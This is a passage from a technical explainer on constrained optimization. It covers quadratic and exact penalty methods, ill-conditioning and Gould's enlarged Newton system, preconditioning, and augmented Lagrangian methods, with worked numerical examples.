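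Gould saw the same growth in a test problem with six variables. The gradient at the old minimizer was 41 after the weight rose tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, and about 4,600 after it rose a thousandfold, from a million to a billion. To avoid this, he used the derivatives at the old minimizer to predict the new one, and started from the predicted point. After the thousandfold increase, the gradient there was 0.019, and Newton's method needed one step instead of four.

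Some schedules raise the weight more than tenfold at each stage, and Gould's lecture slides mention squaring it. The MIT lecture *Penalty methods* recommends a moderate rate, because a faster increase brings the minimizers closer to the solution in fewer stages but makes ill-conditioning more likely to cause trouble.

The width of the curved trough suggests a rough limit on how fast the penalty weight should increase. A quadratic model at the new weight μ′ is accurate over a distance of about 1/√μ′, and the minimizer for the old weight μ is typically about 1/μ from the new one. The old minimizer is therefore within the accurate region only if μ′ is less than about μ², ignoring constants that depend on the problem. Gould's 1989 convergence proof has a similar condition, that each weight must eventually be small compared with the square of the previous one. By this estimate, the weight should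 be raised from about 30 to 1,000 before it is raised to a million.

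## Can a better solver remove the ill-conditioning?

Newton's method reaches the minimizer of the two-variable problem in one step at any penalty weight, because the penalized objective is quadratic. But finding that step requires solving linear equations whose matrix is the penalized Hessian, and an ill-conditioned matrix can magnify rounding errors. In the 1970s this was a common reason to avoid large weights. Later work showed that the errors mostly come from how one writes the equations, and that they often do little harm even when the equations are left in their original form.

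### Rounding errors in Newton's method

Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. By a common rule of thumb, the solution of linear equations with a condition number of 10¹² can lose 12 of them.

The loss begins when the computer adds the penalty's curvature to the objective's. Suppose the constraint in the two-variable problem is u + v = 0 instead of u = 0. The penalized Hessian then has 1 + μ in both diagonal entries and μ off the diagonal. At μ = 10¹⁶, the computer rounds 1 + μ to μ, so all four entries are equal and the matrix is singular. The curvature of 1 along the constraint is lost, and the equations no longer determine how far to move in that direction. At μ = 10¹², neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so the sum retains the curvature to roughly four decimal places.

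Several early remedies changed the coordinate axes. With one axis along the line u + v = 0 and the other across it, the curvatures are 1 and 1 + 2μ, and the computer can store each accurately. Gould (1986) lists methods of this kind, including one that Broyden and Attia presented in 1983. Broyden and Attia also used a form of iterative refinement, which measures how far a first solution is from satisfying the equations and solves again for a correction. Gould notes that they reported considerable success.

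### The enlarged system

Gould kept the original axes and added unknowns instead. Write s for the Newton step, c for the vector of constraint values, and H for the part of the penalized Hessian other than μAᵀA. Newton's equations are

(H + μAᵀA)s = −(∇f + μAᵀc).

Now define w = μ(As + c). The sum As + c is a linear estimate of the constraint values after the step, and w is that estimate multiplied by the weight. Substituting w into Newton's equations, and dividing its definition by μ, gives the enlarged system:

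Hs + Aᵀw = −∇f

As − w/μ = −c.

The step s is the same as before, but the matrix no longer contains a large multiple of AᵀA. The weight appears only as 1/μ, apart from the multiplier estimates μcᵢ inside H, which stabilize near the solution. With the constraint u + v = 0, the computer stores the objective's curvature of 1 separately instead of adding it to a large number that could swamp it.

The new unknown also estimates the Lagrange multiplier, because μ times the violation approaches λ*. For the constraint u = 0, with μ = 999,999 and a start at (2, 0), the enlarged system gives s = (−1.999998, 1) and w = 1.999998, which is close to λ* = 2.

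The condition numbers for this problem show the effect of the change. The enlarged matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so its condition number is computed from the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

| Penalty weight μ | κ of the penalized Hessian | κ of the enlarged system |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 2.27 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 2.61 |
| 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 2.62 |

As μ grows, the term w/μ vanishes and H approaches the Hessian of the Lagrangian, so the limiting matrix does not depend on the weight. Gould points out that this matrix also determines how sensitive the solution of the constrained problem is to small changes in the data. If the matrix is ill-conditioned, the difficulty comes from the original problem. For example, if the objective's curvature in the v direction were 0.0001 instead of 1, κ would be about 16,000 at every large weight. A small change in the objective's slope along v would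 also move the constrained solution by 10,000 times as much, however the equations are written.

### Accurate steps from ill-conditioned equations

Gould (1999), in *Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization*, credits Margaret Wright and Stephen Wright with showing that in many cases a computer can solve the ill-conditioned equations directly and accurately if it uses a backward stable factorization, meaning one whose computed answer exactly solves a slightly altered set of equations. Margaret Wright's *Ill-Conditioning and Computational Error in Interior Methods for Nonlinear Programming* deals with barrier and related methods. Stephen Wright (2001), in *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, finds that, under certain conditions on the iterates, rounding errors are benign in methods that update the variables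 and multipliers together.

The rule of thumb about lost digits describes the worst case over all right-hand sides, and Gould's textbook explains that the right-hand side in Newton's equations is not one of the bad ones. A rough calculation shows why rounding errors do little damage. At a weight of 10¹², rounding changes the matrix entries by about 0.0001. Along the constraint, where the curvature is about 1, this makes the step wrong by about 0.01 per cent, which the next Newton step can correct. Across the constraint, where an error would do more harm, the curvature of about 10¹² makes the error tiny.

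Forsgren and colleagues conclude that the ill-conditioning of barrier methods is harmless under circumstances that almost always hold in practice. They still consider the classical barrier methods inefficient, but for other reasons.

### Gould's test on 15 problems

In 1986 Gould tested the enlarged system on 15 problems from the Hock–Schittkowski collection, a standard set for testing optimization software. The problems were small, with 3 to 15 variables and 3 to 23 constraints. He started each with a weight of 10 and raised it towards a limit of 10¹².

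He saw no sign of a badly determined search direction in any of them, and Newton's method converged at its usual fast rate at every weight. All 15 runs found the published solution, and half of them needed 32 or fewer evaluations of the derivatives. For 12 of the problems, the remaining violation of the active constraints was between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁹. For the other three it was about 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴.

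Gould attributed these larger violations to highly nonlinear constraints and to his rescaling of the constraints before each run. He had compared their values at a typical point and at a randomly perturbed one, then rescaled them so that similar changes in the variables produced similar changes in every constraint. This rescaling alters the effective weight. If a constraint is divided by 10,000, a weight of 10¹² acts like a weight of only 10⁴ on the original constraint, and the violation can then be around 10⁻⁴ by the rule λ*/μ. For one of the three problems, Gould raised the weight to 10²⁴, which reduced the violation to 10⁻¹⁴ but took 16 more evaluations. At that weight, any ordinary curvature of the objective would have been lost to rounding if the penalized Hessian had been formed in double precision.

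Without rescaling, three of the problems still converged but took far more iterations. Most of the extra iterations came in the first minimization, where the penalty weight was only 10, so they had little to do with very large weights.

The enlarged system also helped where the penalized objective curved downwards, as it did at some stage in most of the runs. A plain Newton step can lead uphill there. When the penalized Hessian is positive definite, the enlarged matrix has exactly one negative eigenvalue for each constraint included in it. Any additional negative eigenvalue means there is a direction of downward curvature, which Gould's algorithm followed instead of the Newton step.

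### Starting points and multiplier estimates

Even an accurate Newton step is only as good as the quadratic model behind it. Gould's textbook warns that when the weight is large, the penalized objective remains hard to minimize from an arbitrary starting point, partly because of the curved trough. Trust-region methods limit each step to a region where they rely on the quadratic model, and they can make that region narrow across the trough and long along it. Gould recommends this, as does Cartis in *Penalty methods and augmented Lagrangian methods for nonlinear programming*.

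Poor multiplier estimates can also make the model inaccurate. The matrix H contains μc where the Hessian of the Lagrangian has λ*, and the two values agree only near the penalized minimizer. In the circle problem, μc is 0.49 at the minimizer for μ = 10, close to the true multiplier of 0.5. When μ rises to 100, μc at the same point becomes 4.9. The curvature of H is then about ten times too large, so the model's steps along the circle are about ten times too short. An algorithm can avoid this by treating the multiplier as a separate unknown and keeping the old estimate when μ changes. Cartis says this freedom makes a big difference computationally.

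Barrier methods have a worse version of this problem. For minimizing x subject to x ≥ 1, the barrier minimizer is 1.1 when r = 0.1. If r falls to 0.01, the Newton step from 1.1 goes to 0.2, outside the feasible region. Gould shows that such a step generally leaves the feasible region when r falls by more than half, and that a separate multiplier estimate corrects this too.

Rounding also affects the constraint values. When the weight μ is 10¹², an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the computed value of c becomes an error of 0.0001 in μc. Gould allowed for this by loosening his stopping rule in proportion to the weight, so that at 10¹² he accepted a gradient of length 0.001. He also suggested replacing μc with the value of w from the previous step, but never needed to.

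For large problems, memory can run out first. In his 1999 paper, Gould tried to factorize an enlarged matrix for a problem with 10,000 variables and 7,500 constraints. The matrix had only about 80,000 nonzero entries in its upper triangle, but the factors needed more than 15.7 million numbers and the attempt failed.

### Conjugate gradients with a few large eigenvalues

The conjugate gradient method avoids factorizing the matrix. It combines the gradients from successive steps so that moving in a new direction does not undo progress in earlier ones. On the two-variable problem, it finishes in two steps at any penalty weight, while gradient descent can need millions.

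On a quadratic, k steps of the conjugate gradient method multiply the error along each eigenvector by p(x), where x is the corresponding eigenvalue and p is a polynomial of degree k with p(0) = 1. Of all such polynomials, the method produces the one that makes the function lowest. A single factor (1 − x/Λ) removes the error belonging to a large eigenvalue Λ and barely changes the error at modest eigenvalues, where the factor is close to 1. A heavy penalty with m constraints creates m large eigenvalues. Removing the error that belongs to them takes at most m extra steps, and the other eigenvalues determine how many more steps are needed.

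Suppose there are five constraints, the other eigenvalues lie between 1 and 100, and the error is the square root of the function's height above its minimum. The standard convergence bound, combined with this argument, guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the error within 43 steps, however large the weight. If the largest eigenvalue is 10⁸, the bound without using the gap between the large and modest eigenvalues is about 38,000 steps.

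This advantage shrinks when there are many constraints with widely spread eigenvalues. Rounding can also bring back errors that the method had already removed, and the steep direction changes as the algorithm moves along a curved trough. These effects help explain why conjugate gradients can still perform poorly on penalized problems.

### Preconditioning

Gradient descent itself can improve if it uses the constraint gradients. Hager, in *Dual Techniques for Constrained Optimization*, multiplies the gradient of the penalized objective by (I + μAᵀA)⁻¹ before taking a step, where I is the identity matrix. This is a form of preconditioning, a change of variables that evens out the curvatures. For one constraint with gradient a, it replaces the gradient g with

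g − a(a·g)/(‖a‖² + 1/μ).

When μ is large, the subtraction removes almost all of the gradient's component across the constraint, which the penalty had inflated, and leaves the component along the constraint unchanged. In the two-variable problem, one such step of size 1 reaches the minimizer for any μ. Hager proves that under suitable conditions the condition number after preconditioning stays bounded as μ grows. He used the preconditioner with conjugate gradients to find the best way to coat a surface, and reports practically no convergence without it.

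The curved trough still limits the length of a step, but in the circle problem with a penalty weight of a million, it allows steps thousands of times longer than plain gradient descent can take.

### What these methods need from a neural network

Using Gould's enlarged system requires computing second derivatives and the gradient of every constraint, then solving linear equations with one unknown for each variable and constraint. For a network with a billion parameters, the full Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so no computer can store it, let alone factorize it. The conjugate gradient method requires only products of the Hessian with a vector, and automatic differentiation can compute each product in roughly the time it takes to compute a few gradients. Researchers have used second-order methods to train neural networks, including physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential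 equation through a penalty in the loss.

Hager's preconditioner needs no second derivatives, but the developer with one forbidden output would have to compute the gradient of that output's probability separately from the gradient of the task loss. The usual training program adds the penalty to the task loss and computes only the gradient of the sum, so the developer would need a second gradient computation at each step.

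## Can a finite penalty enforce a constraint exactly?

Newton's method and preconditioning make a very large weight easier to work with, but a different penalty can enforce the constraint exactly with a small weight. In the two-variable problem of minimizing ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² subject to u = 0, we can replace the penalty (μ/2)u² with μ|u|. For positive u, the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to u is then u − 2 + μ. When μ is less than 2, this derivative is zero at u = 2 − μ. When μ is 2 or more, it is positive for every positive u, so the minimizer is exactly u = 0.

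| Penalty weight μ | Violation with (μ/2)u² | Violation with μ\|u\| |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 0 |

The threshold of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier λ*. A small violation δ lowers the objective by about 2δ, while the unsquared penalty adds μδ. Once μ exceeds 2, the penalty is larger than the reduction in the objective for every δ.

With several constraints, the usual choice is the ℓ1 penalty, which is μ times the sum of the absolute violations and is named after the ℓ1 norm. An inequality contributes a hinge term. For the constraint u ≤ 0, this term is μ max(0, u), and the threshold is again 2. For the constraint u ≤ 3, which the unconstrained minimizer already satisfies, the multiplier is zero and any positive weight is large enough.

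### The exactness theorem

Suppose a feasible point x* satisfies ∇f + ∑λᵢ*∇cᵢ = 0, and the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction tangent to the constraints. Then x* is a strict local minimizer of f + μ∑|cᵢ| for every μ greater than the largest |λᵢ*|. The result extends to inequality constraints under a similar curvature condition.

The proof is short for a single constraint whose Lagrangian is convex. If μ is at least |λ*|, then μ|c(x)| is at least λ*c(x) for every x, so

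f(x) + μ|c(x)| ≥ f(x) + λ*c(x) ≥ f(x*) + λ*c(x*) = f(x*).

The second inequality holds because the Lagrangian is convex and has zero gradient at x*, so it is lowest there. No point has a lower total than x*, so x* is a global minimizer. This argument applies to the circle problem, where the Lagrangian x₁ + x₂ + ½(x₁² + x₂² − 2) is convex even though the feasible set is not.

In general, the theorem guarantees only a local minimizer. In the earlier problem of minimizing −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, the multiplier is 10. With an ℓ1 weight of 11, the solution (1, 0) is a local minimizer, but gradient descent that starts to the right of x = 1.1 moves away from it indefinitely. No ℓ1 weight can rule out such divergence, because −5x² eventually falls faster than μ|x − 1| rises. A quadratic penalty with a weight above 10 does rule it out. An exact penalty can also trap an algorithm at an infeasible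 point, as the quadratic penalty did near u = 1 with the constraint u³ − 3u + 3 = 0.

The threshold depends on how the penalty combines the violations. Suppose two equality constraints have multipliers 3 and 4. A penalty on the sum of the absolute violations needs a weight above 4, the largest multiplier. A penalty on the largest violation needs a weight above 7, the sum of the multipliers, and a penalty on the Euclidean length of the vector of violations needs a weight above 5, the length of the vector of multipliers. *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) proves the general rule, in which the threshold is the dual norm of the multipliers.

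Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, describes the big-M method of linear programming as a forerunner of exact penalties. That method adds auxiliary variables to make a starting point easy to find, and penalizes them with a coefficient M so large that they must be zero in the final solution. I. I. Eremin in 1966 and W. I. Zangwill in 1967 proved exactness for convex problems. Zangwill stresses in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* that a convex problem then needs only one unconstrained optimization. In 1969 T. Pietrzykowski extended the result to nonconvex problems whose active constraints have linearly independent gradients.

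Han and Mangasarian weakened that condition. They require linear independence only for the equality constraints, plus a direction that, to first order, moves strictly inside every active inequality and leaves the equalities unchanged. At a strict local solution, this guarantees that some finite weight is enough, but it does not give the weight's value.

### Why an exact penalty needs a kink

The graph of |u| has a sharp corner, or kink, at zero, and every exact penalty built from the constraint function alone must have one. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves this for a penalty μh(c(x)), where h is never negative and h(0) = 0. Suppose that h is differentiable. It has a minimum at zero, so h′(0) = 0. At the constrained solution x*, where c(x*) = 0, the gradient of the total is

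∇f(x*) + μh′(0)∇c(x*) = ∇f(x*).

If x* minimizes the total, this gradient must be zero. The objective would then be stationary at x* even without the constraint, which is not true in general. In the two-variable problem, the gradient of f at (0, 1) is (−2, 0), so no differentiable h enforces the constraint exactly at any weight.

Han and Mangasarian assume that h rises from zero with a positive, finite slope. The squared violation does not meet this condition, but the violation plus its square does.

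Rounding off the kink, for example by replacing |u| with √(u² + 0.0001), brings back most of the ill-conditioning. With a weight of 4, the minimizer moves to u ≈ 0.006 and the condition number is about 260, compared with about 350 for a quadratic penalty that leaves the same violation.

Roger Fletcher found a smooth exact penalty by including derivatives in the penalty itself, which the proof above does not allow for. At each point x, his method computes the multiplier λ(x) that brings ∇f + λ∇c closest to zero, and then minimizes

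f(x) + λ(x)c(x) + (μ/2)c(x)².

In the two-variable problem, λ(x) = 2 − u and the function simplifies to 2 + ½(μ − 1)u² + ½(v − 1)². For any μ above 1, its minimizer is exactly (0, 1), and at μ = 2 the condition number is 1. *An exact penalty function for nonlinear programming with inequalities* (Fletcher, 1973) covers inequality constraints.

Differentiable exact penalty functions require more computation. Evaluating one takes the gradients of the objective and the constraints, and its gradient involves their second derivatives. These functions are useful alongside methods that already compute second derivatives. *Enlarging the Region of Convergence of Newton's Method for Constrained Optimization* (Bertsekas, 1982) uses penalties of this kind, due to Di Pillo and Grippo, to make Newton's method less dependent on a good starting point.

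### Gradient steps across the kink

Gradient descent with a fixed step size s does not settle at a kink. In the two-variable problem, the next step moves u down by about s(μ − 2) if u is slightly positive, and up by about s(μ + 2) if it is slightly negative. When the weight μ is large, both jumps are close to sμ. With s = 0.1 and μ = 1,000, the iterates end up alternating between about u = 55 and u = −51, although the minimizer is exactly zero.

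A smaller step size s shrinks the jumps but slows progress on the objective. To keep |u| below 0.001 at a weight of 3, s must be about 0.0002, and gradient descent then takes about 35,000 steps to cut the error in v by a factor of 1,000. At a weight of a million, it takes about 6.9 billion steps. A quadratic penalty with a weight of 1,999 has a violation of 0.001 at its minimizer and needs only about 14,000 steps for the same reduction. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step therefore doesn't benefit here from the penalty being exact. If the step size decreases during the run, the jumps shrink toward zero.

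The hinge penalty produces a similar but asymmetric motion. With the constraint u ≤ 0, μ = 1,000 and s = 0.001, one step from just outside the feasible region moves u to about −1. The penalty is zero there, so only the objective determines the steps, and u takes about 400 of them to return to the boundary before it jumps again. Most of the iterates are feasible, but at u = −1 and v = 1 the objective is 4.5, compared with 2 at the solution.

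Specialized software avoids this by treating the kink explicitly. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* replaces each |c| by r + t, where r and t are nonnegative and c = r − t. With a quadratic model of the objective and linear models of the constraints, each step is a smooth quadratic program that a standard solver can handle. In the two-variable problem, where these models are exact, one step reaches the solution at any weight above 2.

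### What an excessive weight costs

Raising the weight above the threshold does not improve the minimizer and can make it harder to reach. In the circle problem, the threshold is 0.5. From (1, −1), a straight step of length t along the tangent lowers the objective by √2t and adds a penalty of μt². The total falls only if t is less than √2/μ, which is 1.4 at a weight of 1 and about 0.0000014 at a weight of a million. With a weight of a million, the quadratic penalty allows steps of up to 0.014 from the same point. When the constraint is curved, an unnecessarily large ℓ1 weight can therefore slow an algorithm more than the same weight in a quadratic penalty.

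Burke identifies a related difficulty with using nondifferentiable penalties in algorithms, the Maratos effect, which occurs in Newton-like methods. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) extends Newton's method to constrained problems by minimizing a quadratic model subject to linearized constraints. Many versions accept the resulting step only if it reduces an exact penalty function.

A full SQP step from a point on the circle 0.14 away from the solution lands 0.007 away, 20 times closer. The step lowers the objective by 0.02 but leaves the circle, creating a violation of 0.02, so the objective plus μ times the violation changes by 0.02(μ − 1). If the weight μ is above 1, only twice the threshold, this total rises and the algorithm rejects an excellent step. The watchdog technique avoids this by allowing temporary increases. Another remedy adds a small correction that brings the step back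 towards the constraint.

### Choosing the weight

Users rarely know λ*, so they rarely know the threshold. The simplest rule multiplies the weight by 5 or 10 whenever the minimizer is infeasible. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* reports that this sometimes works well, but that a weight that starts too low can require many rounds of minimization, and the iterates may move away from the solution during them. For example, when minimizing x subject to x ≥ 1 with a weight below 1, the penalized objective falls without limit as x decreases.

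Another rule keeps the weight slightly above the largest current multiplier estimate. The rule needs a safety margin because the estimate may be poor. In the two-variable problem, an ℓ1 penalty with the earlier estimate of 1.8 as the weight leaves a violation of 0.2.

For convex problems with inequality constraints, Zangwill gave a bound that does not require multipliers. If there is a single constraint, x₀ satisfies it with slack d, and f* is the best feasible objective value, then any penalty weight above (f(x₀) − f* + 1)/d enforces the constraint exactly. For the constraint u ≤ 0 and x₀ = (−1, 1), the bound is 3.5, while the true threshold is 2. The bound remains valid if f* is replaced by a lower bound on the objective, and using zero raises it to 5.5.

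Burke and Han (1989), in *A Robust Sequential Quadratic Programming Method*, adjust the weight from the proposed step. Let d be the step, H the matrix in the quadratic model, and Δ the predicted change in the violation, which is negative if the step helps. The algorithm keeps the weight if

∇f·d + μΔ ≤ −dᵀHd,

which means that the step promises a large enough fall in the total. Otherwise it raises the weight to the smallest value that satisfies the condition, or doubles it if that is larger.

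Suppose the algorithm starts the two-variable problem at (2, 0) with a weight of μ = 1. The step is (−2, 1), with ∇f·d = −1, Δ = −2 and dᵀHd = 5. The condition becomes −1 − 2μ ≤ −5, so the rule raises the weight to 2, which is the exact threshold. Burke and Han warn that the weight may grow without bound if Δ comes arbitrarily close to zero, which can happen. They devote a section to conditions that rule this out.

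Exact penalties fell out of favour in the 1990s because of difficulties like these, according to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. Researchers turned to filter methods, which need no weight because they compare the objective and the constraint violation separately. Interest in penalties later revived, partly because they cope with degenerate problems. According to the textbook chapter, newer updating rules have largely solved the problem of choosing the weight, at least in some implementations.

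One such rule solves two subproblems at each iteration. The first finds how much the constraint violation could fall, and the second chooses a step that achieves a fixed fraction of that reduction while also improving the objective. Burke, Curtis and colleagues (2020), in *Inexact Sequential Quadratic Optimization with Penalty Parameter Updates within the QP Solver*, solve only one subproblem approximately per iteration and adjust the penalty weight while the solver is running. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, the adjustments stop once the weight is large enough. If the constraints are inconsistent, the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the violation.

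### When no finite weight is enough

For some problems no such rule can succeed. Consider minimizing x subject to x² = 0, for which x = 0 is the only feasible point. As with u² = 0 earlier, the constraint function has zero gradient there, so no multiplier exists. Because x² is never negative, the ℓ1 penalty μ|x²| is simply μx², which has no kink. The total x + μx² has its minimum at

x = −1/(2μ),

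which is nonzero at every weight.

Here the objective's improvement per unit of relaxation grows without bound as the relaxation shrinks. Allowing x² to reach 0.01 lowers the best objective value by 0.1, or 10 per unit. Allowing it to reach 0.000001 lowers the value by 0.001, or 1,000 per unit. So for any penalty weight, a small enough violation lowers the objective by more than the penalty it adds.

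The same comparison gives a general test. A solution x* minimizes f + μ|c| over all points only if μ is at least

(f(x*) − f(x))/|c(x)|

at every infeasible x. In the two-variable problem this ratio is 2 − u/2 for v = 1, and it stays below 2 for positive u. For x² = 0 it is −1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero from below. Burke describes a problem as calm at a solution if the ratio is bounded near that solution, and shows that calmness is equivalent to the existence of a finite exact weight for a local minimum.

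The ratio can also grow without limit far from the solution. For −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, the ratio at x = 1 + t and y = 0 is 10 + 5t for t > 0, so the ℓ1 penalty is exact only locally. In *Exact Penalty Functions in Optimization with Unbounded Constraint Sets*, Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen (2025) study when exactness holds globally and show that it is equivalent to a global form of calmness. If a training loss is never negative, the ratio can't grow without limit at large violations, because the loss can improve by at most f(x*).

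Exactness can fail even when every constraint has a nonzero gradient. Han and Mangasarian minimize x₁ subject to x₁² − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁² + x₂ ≤ 0. Only the origin satisfies both constraints, and their gradients there are (0, −1) and (0, 1). No combination of these can cancel the objective's gradient, (1, 0). With hinge penalties of weight μ, the minimizer has x₁ = −1/(4μ), which is nonzero for every finite μ. Together the two constraints force x₁² to be zero, as in the one-variable problem, though less obviously.

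### Losses that are flat at zero

Any differentiable loss that is never negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, because it has a minimum there. Examples include the mean squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Penalizing such a loss with a finite weight cannot make it exactly zero unless the objective is already stationary at the solution. Adding an absolute value or a hinge at zero leaves the loss unchanged. In the two-variable problem with the constraint written as u² = 0, the ℓ1 penalty is μu², which is a quadratic penalty with weight 2μ and leaves a violation of u = 2/(1 + 2μ).

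Taking the square root of the loss restores the kink. In the example, √(u²) is |u|, and a weight of 2 is again enough. For several squared errors, the corresponding penalty is the square root of their sum.

The developer can instead accept a positive tolerance and use the hinge penalty μ max(0, u² − ε). The kink is then at u = √ε, where u² has a positive slope, and the threshold is (2 − √ε)/(2√ε), or about 1/√ε. For ε = 0.0001, which allows u to reach 0.01, the weight must be at least 99.5. Writing the same requirement as |u| ≤ 0.01 lowers the threshold to 1.99.

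Tighter tolerances on the squared loss need much larger weights. With ε = 10⁻¹², the threshold weight is just under a million. If the developer tightens ε to 10⁻¹⁴ but leaves the weight at a million, u settles at about 10⁻⁶, ten times the permitted value.

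## How do augmented Lagrangians avoid very large weights?

A quadratic penalty leaves a violation because it has no slope at zero violation to balance the slope of the objective. An exact penalty gets that slope from a kink, which plain gradient descent handles badly. In 1969 Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed a method that adds a smooth term, λc(x), to supply the slope. People first called it the method of multipliers and now usually call it the augmented Lagrangian method.

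### Cancelling the systematic violation

With a quadratic penalty, the product μc has to supply the whole multiplier λ*, so the violation is about λ*/μ. Adding λc(x) gives the augmented Lagrangian, f + λc + (μ/2)c², whose gradient is zero where

∇f + (λ + μc)∇c = 0.

Now the sum λ + μc has to supply λ*, so

c ≈ (λ* − λ)/μ.

The violation depends on the error in the estimate λ rather than on the size of λ*. With λ* = 1,000 and a weight of a million, an estimate that is off by 1 reduces the violation from about 0.001 to about 0.000001. In Courant's spring picture, λ is a constant force that cancels most of the objective's pull, so the spring barely stretches.

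The same equation shows how to improve the estimate. After each minimization, λ + μc is close to λ*, so the algorithm sets

λ ← λ + μc(x)

and minimizes again.

In the two-variable problem, the augmented Lagrangian is ½(u − 2)² + ½(v − 1)² + λu + (μ/2)u². Its minimizer is u = (2 − λ)/(1 + μ), v = 1. With μ = 9 and a first estimate of λ = 0, three rounds give these results:

| Round | Estimate λ | Violation u | Condition number κ | κ for a quadratic penalty with the same violation |
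|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.002 | 10 | 1,000 |

The term λu is linear and adds no curvature, so κ stays at 10 while the violation falls tenfold per round.

Gradient descent from (2, 0) with a step size of 0.1 takes 66 steps in the first round and one in each of the others. A quadratic penalty whose weight rises gradually from 9 to 99 to 999 also takes 68 steps, because the best value of v does not depend on the weight. The advantage of the augmented Lagrangian is clearer when the constraint is curved. In the circle problem with μ = 10, three rounds reduce the violation from 0.049 to 0.0006 to 0.000007. A quadratic penalty needs a weight of about 68,000 to reach the same final violation, which gives it a condition number of about 540,000, compared with about 80 for the augmented Lagrangian. From (1, −1), a straight step along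 the tangent can lower the augmented Lagrangian if it is shorter than about 0.6, but the limit is 0.035 with the heavy quadratic penalty.

### Conditions for convergence

Two theorems in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* justify the method near a solution x*. Both assume that the constraint gradients are linearly independent at x* and that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction tangent to the constraints.

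By the first theorem, if the multiplier estimate λ is exactly λ*, there is a finite threshold μ̄ such that x* is a strict local minimizer of the augmented Lagrangian for every weight μ ≥ μ̄. The augmented Lagrangian's gradient is zero at x* for any μ, and its Hessian there is the Lagrangian's Hessian plus μAᵀA, where the rows of A are the constraint gradients. The Lagrangian already curves upwards in directions tangent to the constraints, and a large enough μ outweighs any downward curvature in other directions.

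The proof that an exact penalty needs a kink covers only functions of the violation that are never negative. It does not apply here because λ*c + (μ/2)c² is negative for small violations on one side of the constraint.

The second theorem allows for an error in the estimate. There are positive constants δ, ε and M such that, if μ ≥ μ̄ and ‖λ − λ*‖ ≤ μδ, the augmented Lagrangian has exactly one minimizer within a distance ε of x*. The distance from this minimizer to x* and the error in the updated multiplier are both at most

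M‖λ − λ*‖/μ.

An augmented Lagrangian method can improve accuracy by using a better multiplier estimate or a larger weight, while the quadratic penalty method can only use a larger weight. Once the weight μ exceeds M, each round reduces the error in the multiplier by at least a fixed factor, so μ doesn't have to keep increasing.

A weight above μ̄ may still be too small for the updates to converge. For the problem of minimizing −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, the augmented Lagrangian has a minimizer for every weight above 10. Each round of minimizing and updating multiplies the error in λ by −10/(μ − 10). The error doubles and changes sign each round at μ = 15, keeps its size at μ = 20, and shrinks only when μ is above 20. At μ = 110, it shrinks tenfold per round, and the condition number is 50.

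The condition on the constraint gradients matters just as much. If the developer writes u = 0 as u² = 0, no multiplier exists, and λ grows by μu² in every round without converging. With μ = 9, u takes between four and five million rounds to fall to 0.002. By then λ is about 500, and the curvature of the term λu² has raised κ to about 1,000, so the growing multiplier has made the problem ill-conditioned again.

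### Inequalities and the clipped multiplier

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Powell extended the method to inequalities. For a constraint g(x) ≤ ε, the difference d = g(x) − ε is negative when the constraint has slack. The ordinary Lagrangian adds λd to the objective. Maximizing this term over λ ≥ 0 gives zero at a feasible point and infinity at any other. Minimizing the objective plus this maximum would solve the constrained problem, but no algorithm can minimize a function with an infinite jump.

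The augmented Lagrangian smooths the jump by charging for any move away from the current estimate λ. It adds to the objective the largest value of

λ′d − (λ′ − λ)²/(2μ)

over all λ′ ≥ 0. The maximum occurs at λ′ = max(0, λ + μd), which is also the new multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + μd).

Where λ + μd is positive, the added term is λd + (μ/2)d², the same as for an equality constraint. Elsewhere it is the constant −λ²/(2μ), which does not affect the gradient.

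For the constraint u ≤ 0, the rounds are the same as in the table. The unconstrained minimizer (2, 1) already satisfies the constraint u ≤ 3, so the correct multiplier is zero. Suppose the algorithm starts with μ = 9 and a wrong multiplier estimate, λ = 5. The minimizer is still (2, 1), where d = 2 − 3 = −1 and λ + μd = 5 − 9 = −4. Clipping then sets the multiplier to zero.

The multiplier also moves the point where the curvature changes. With a quadratic penalty on u ≤ 0, the curvature jumps from 1 to 1 + μ at the boundary, u = 0. With λ = 2 and μ = 9, the jump is at u = −0.22, so near the solution the function is an ordinary quadratic on both sides.

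### When to raise the weight

A practical algorithm has to decide after each minimization whether the weight is large enough. LANCELOT, a package for large optimization problems by Andrew Conn, Nick Gould and Philippe Toint, compares the violation with a tolerance that it adjusts as it goes. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, it starts with a weight of 10 and a tolerance of 1/10^0.1, or about 0.79, and then follows two rules:

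- If the violation is within the tolerance, LANCELOT updates the multipliers, keeps the weight and divides the tolerance by μ^0.9.
- If the violation is too large, it keeps the multipliers, multiplies the weight by 100 and resets the tolerance to 1/μ^0.1, using the new weight.

Each round also requires the next minimization to be more accurate. In the two-variable problem, the first violation is 0.18, which passes the test. After that, the violation falls 11-fold per round and the tolerance only about eightfold, so the weight stays at 10. If the objective were ½(u − 200)² + ½(v − 1)² instead, λ* would be 200 and the first violation about 18. LANCELOT would raise the weight to 1,000, which would cut the violation to 0.2, within the new tolerance of 0.5. After that, multiplier updates alone would reduce the violation further.

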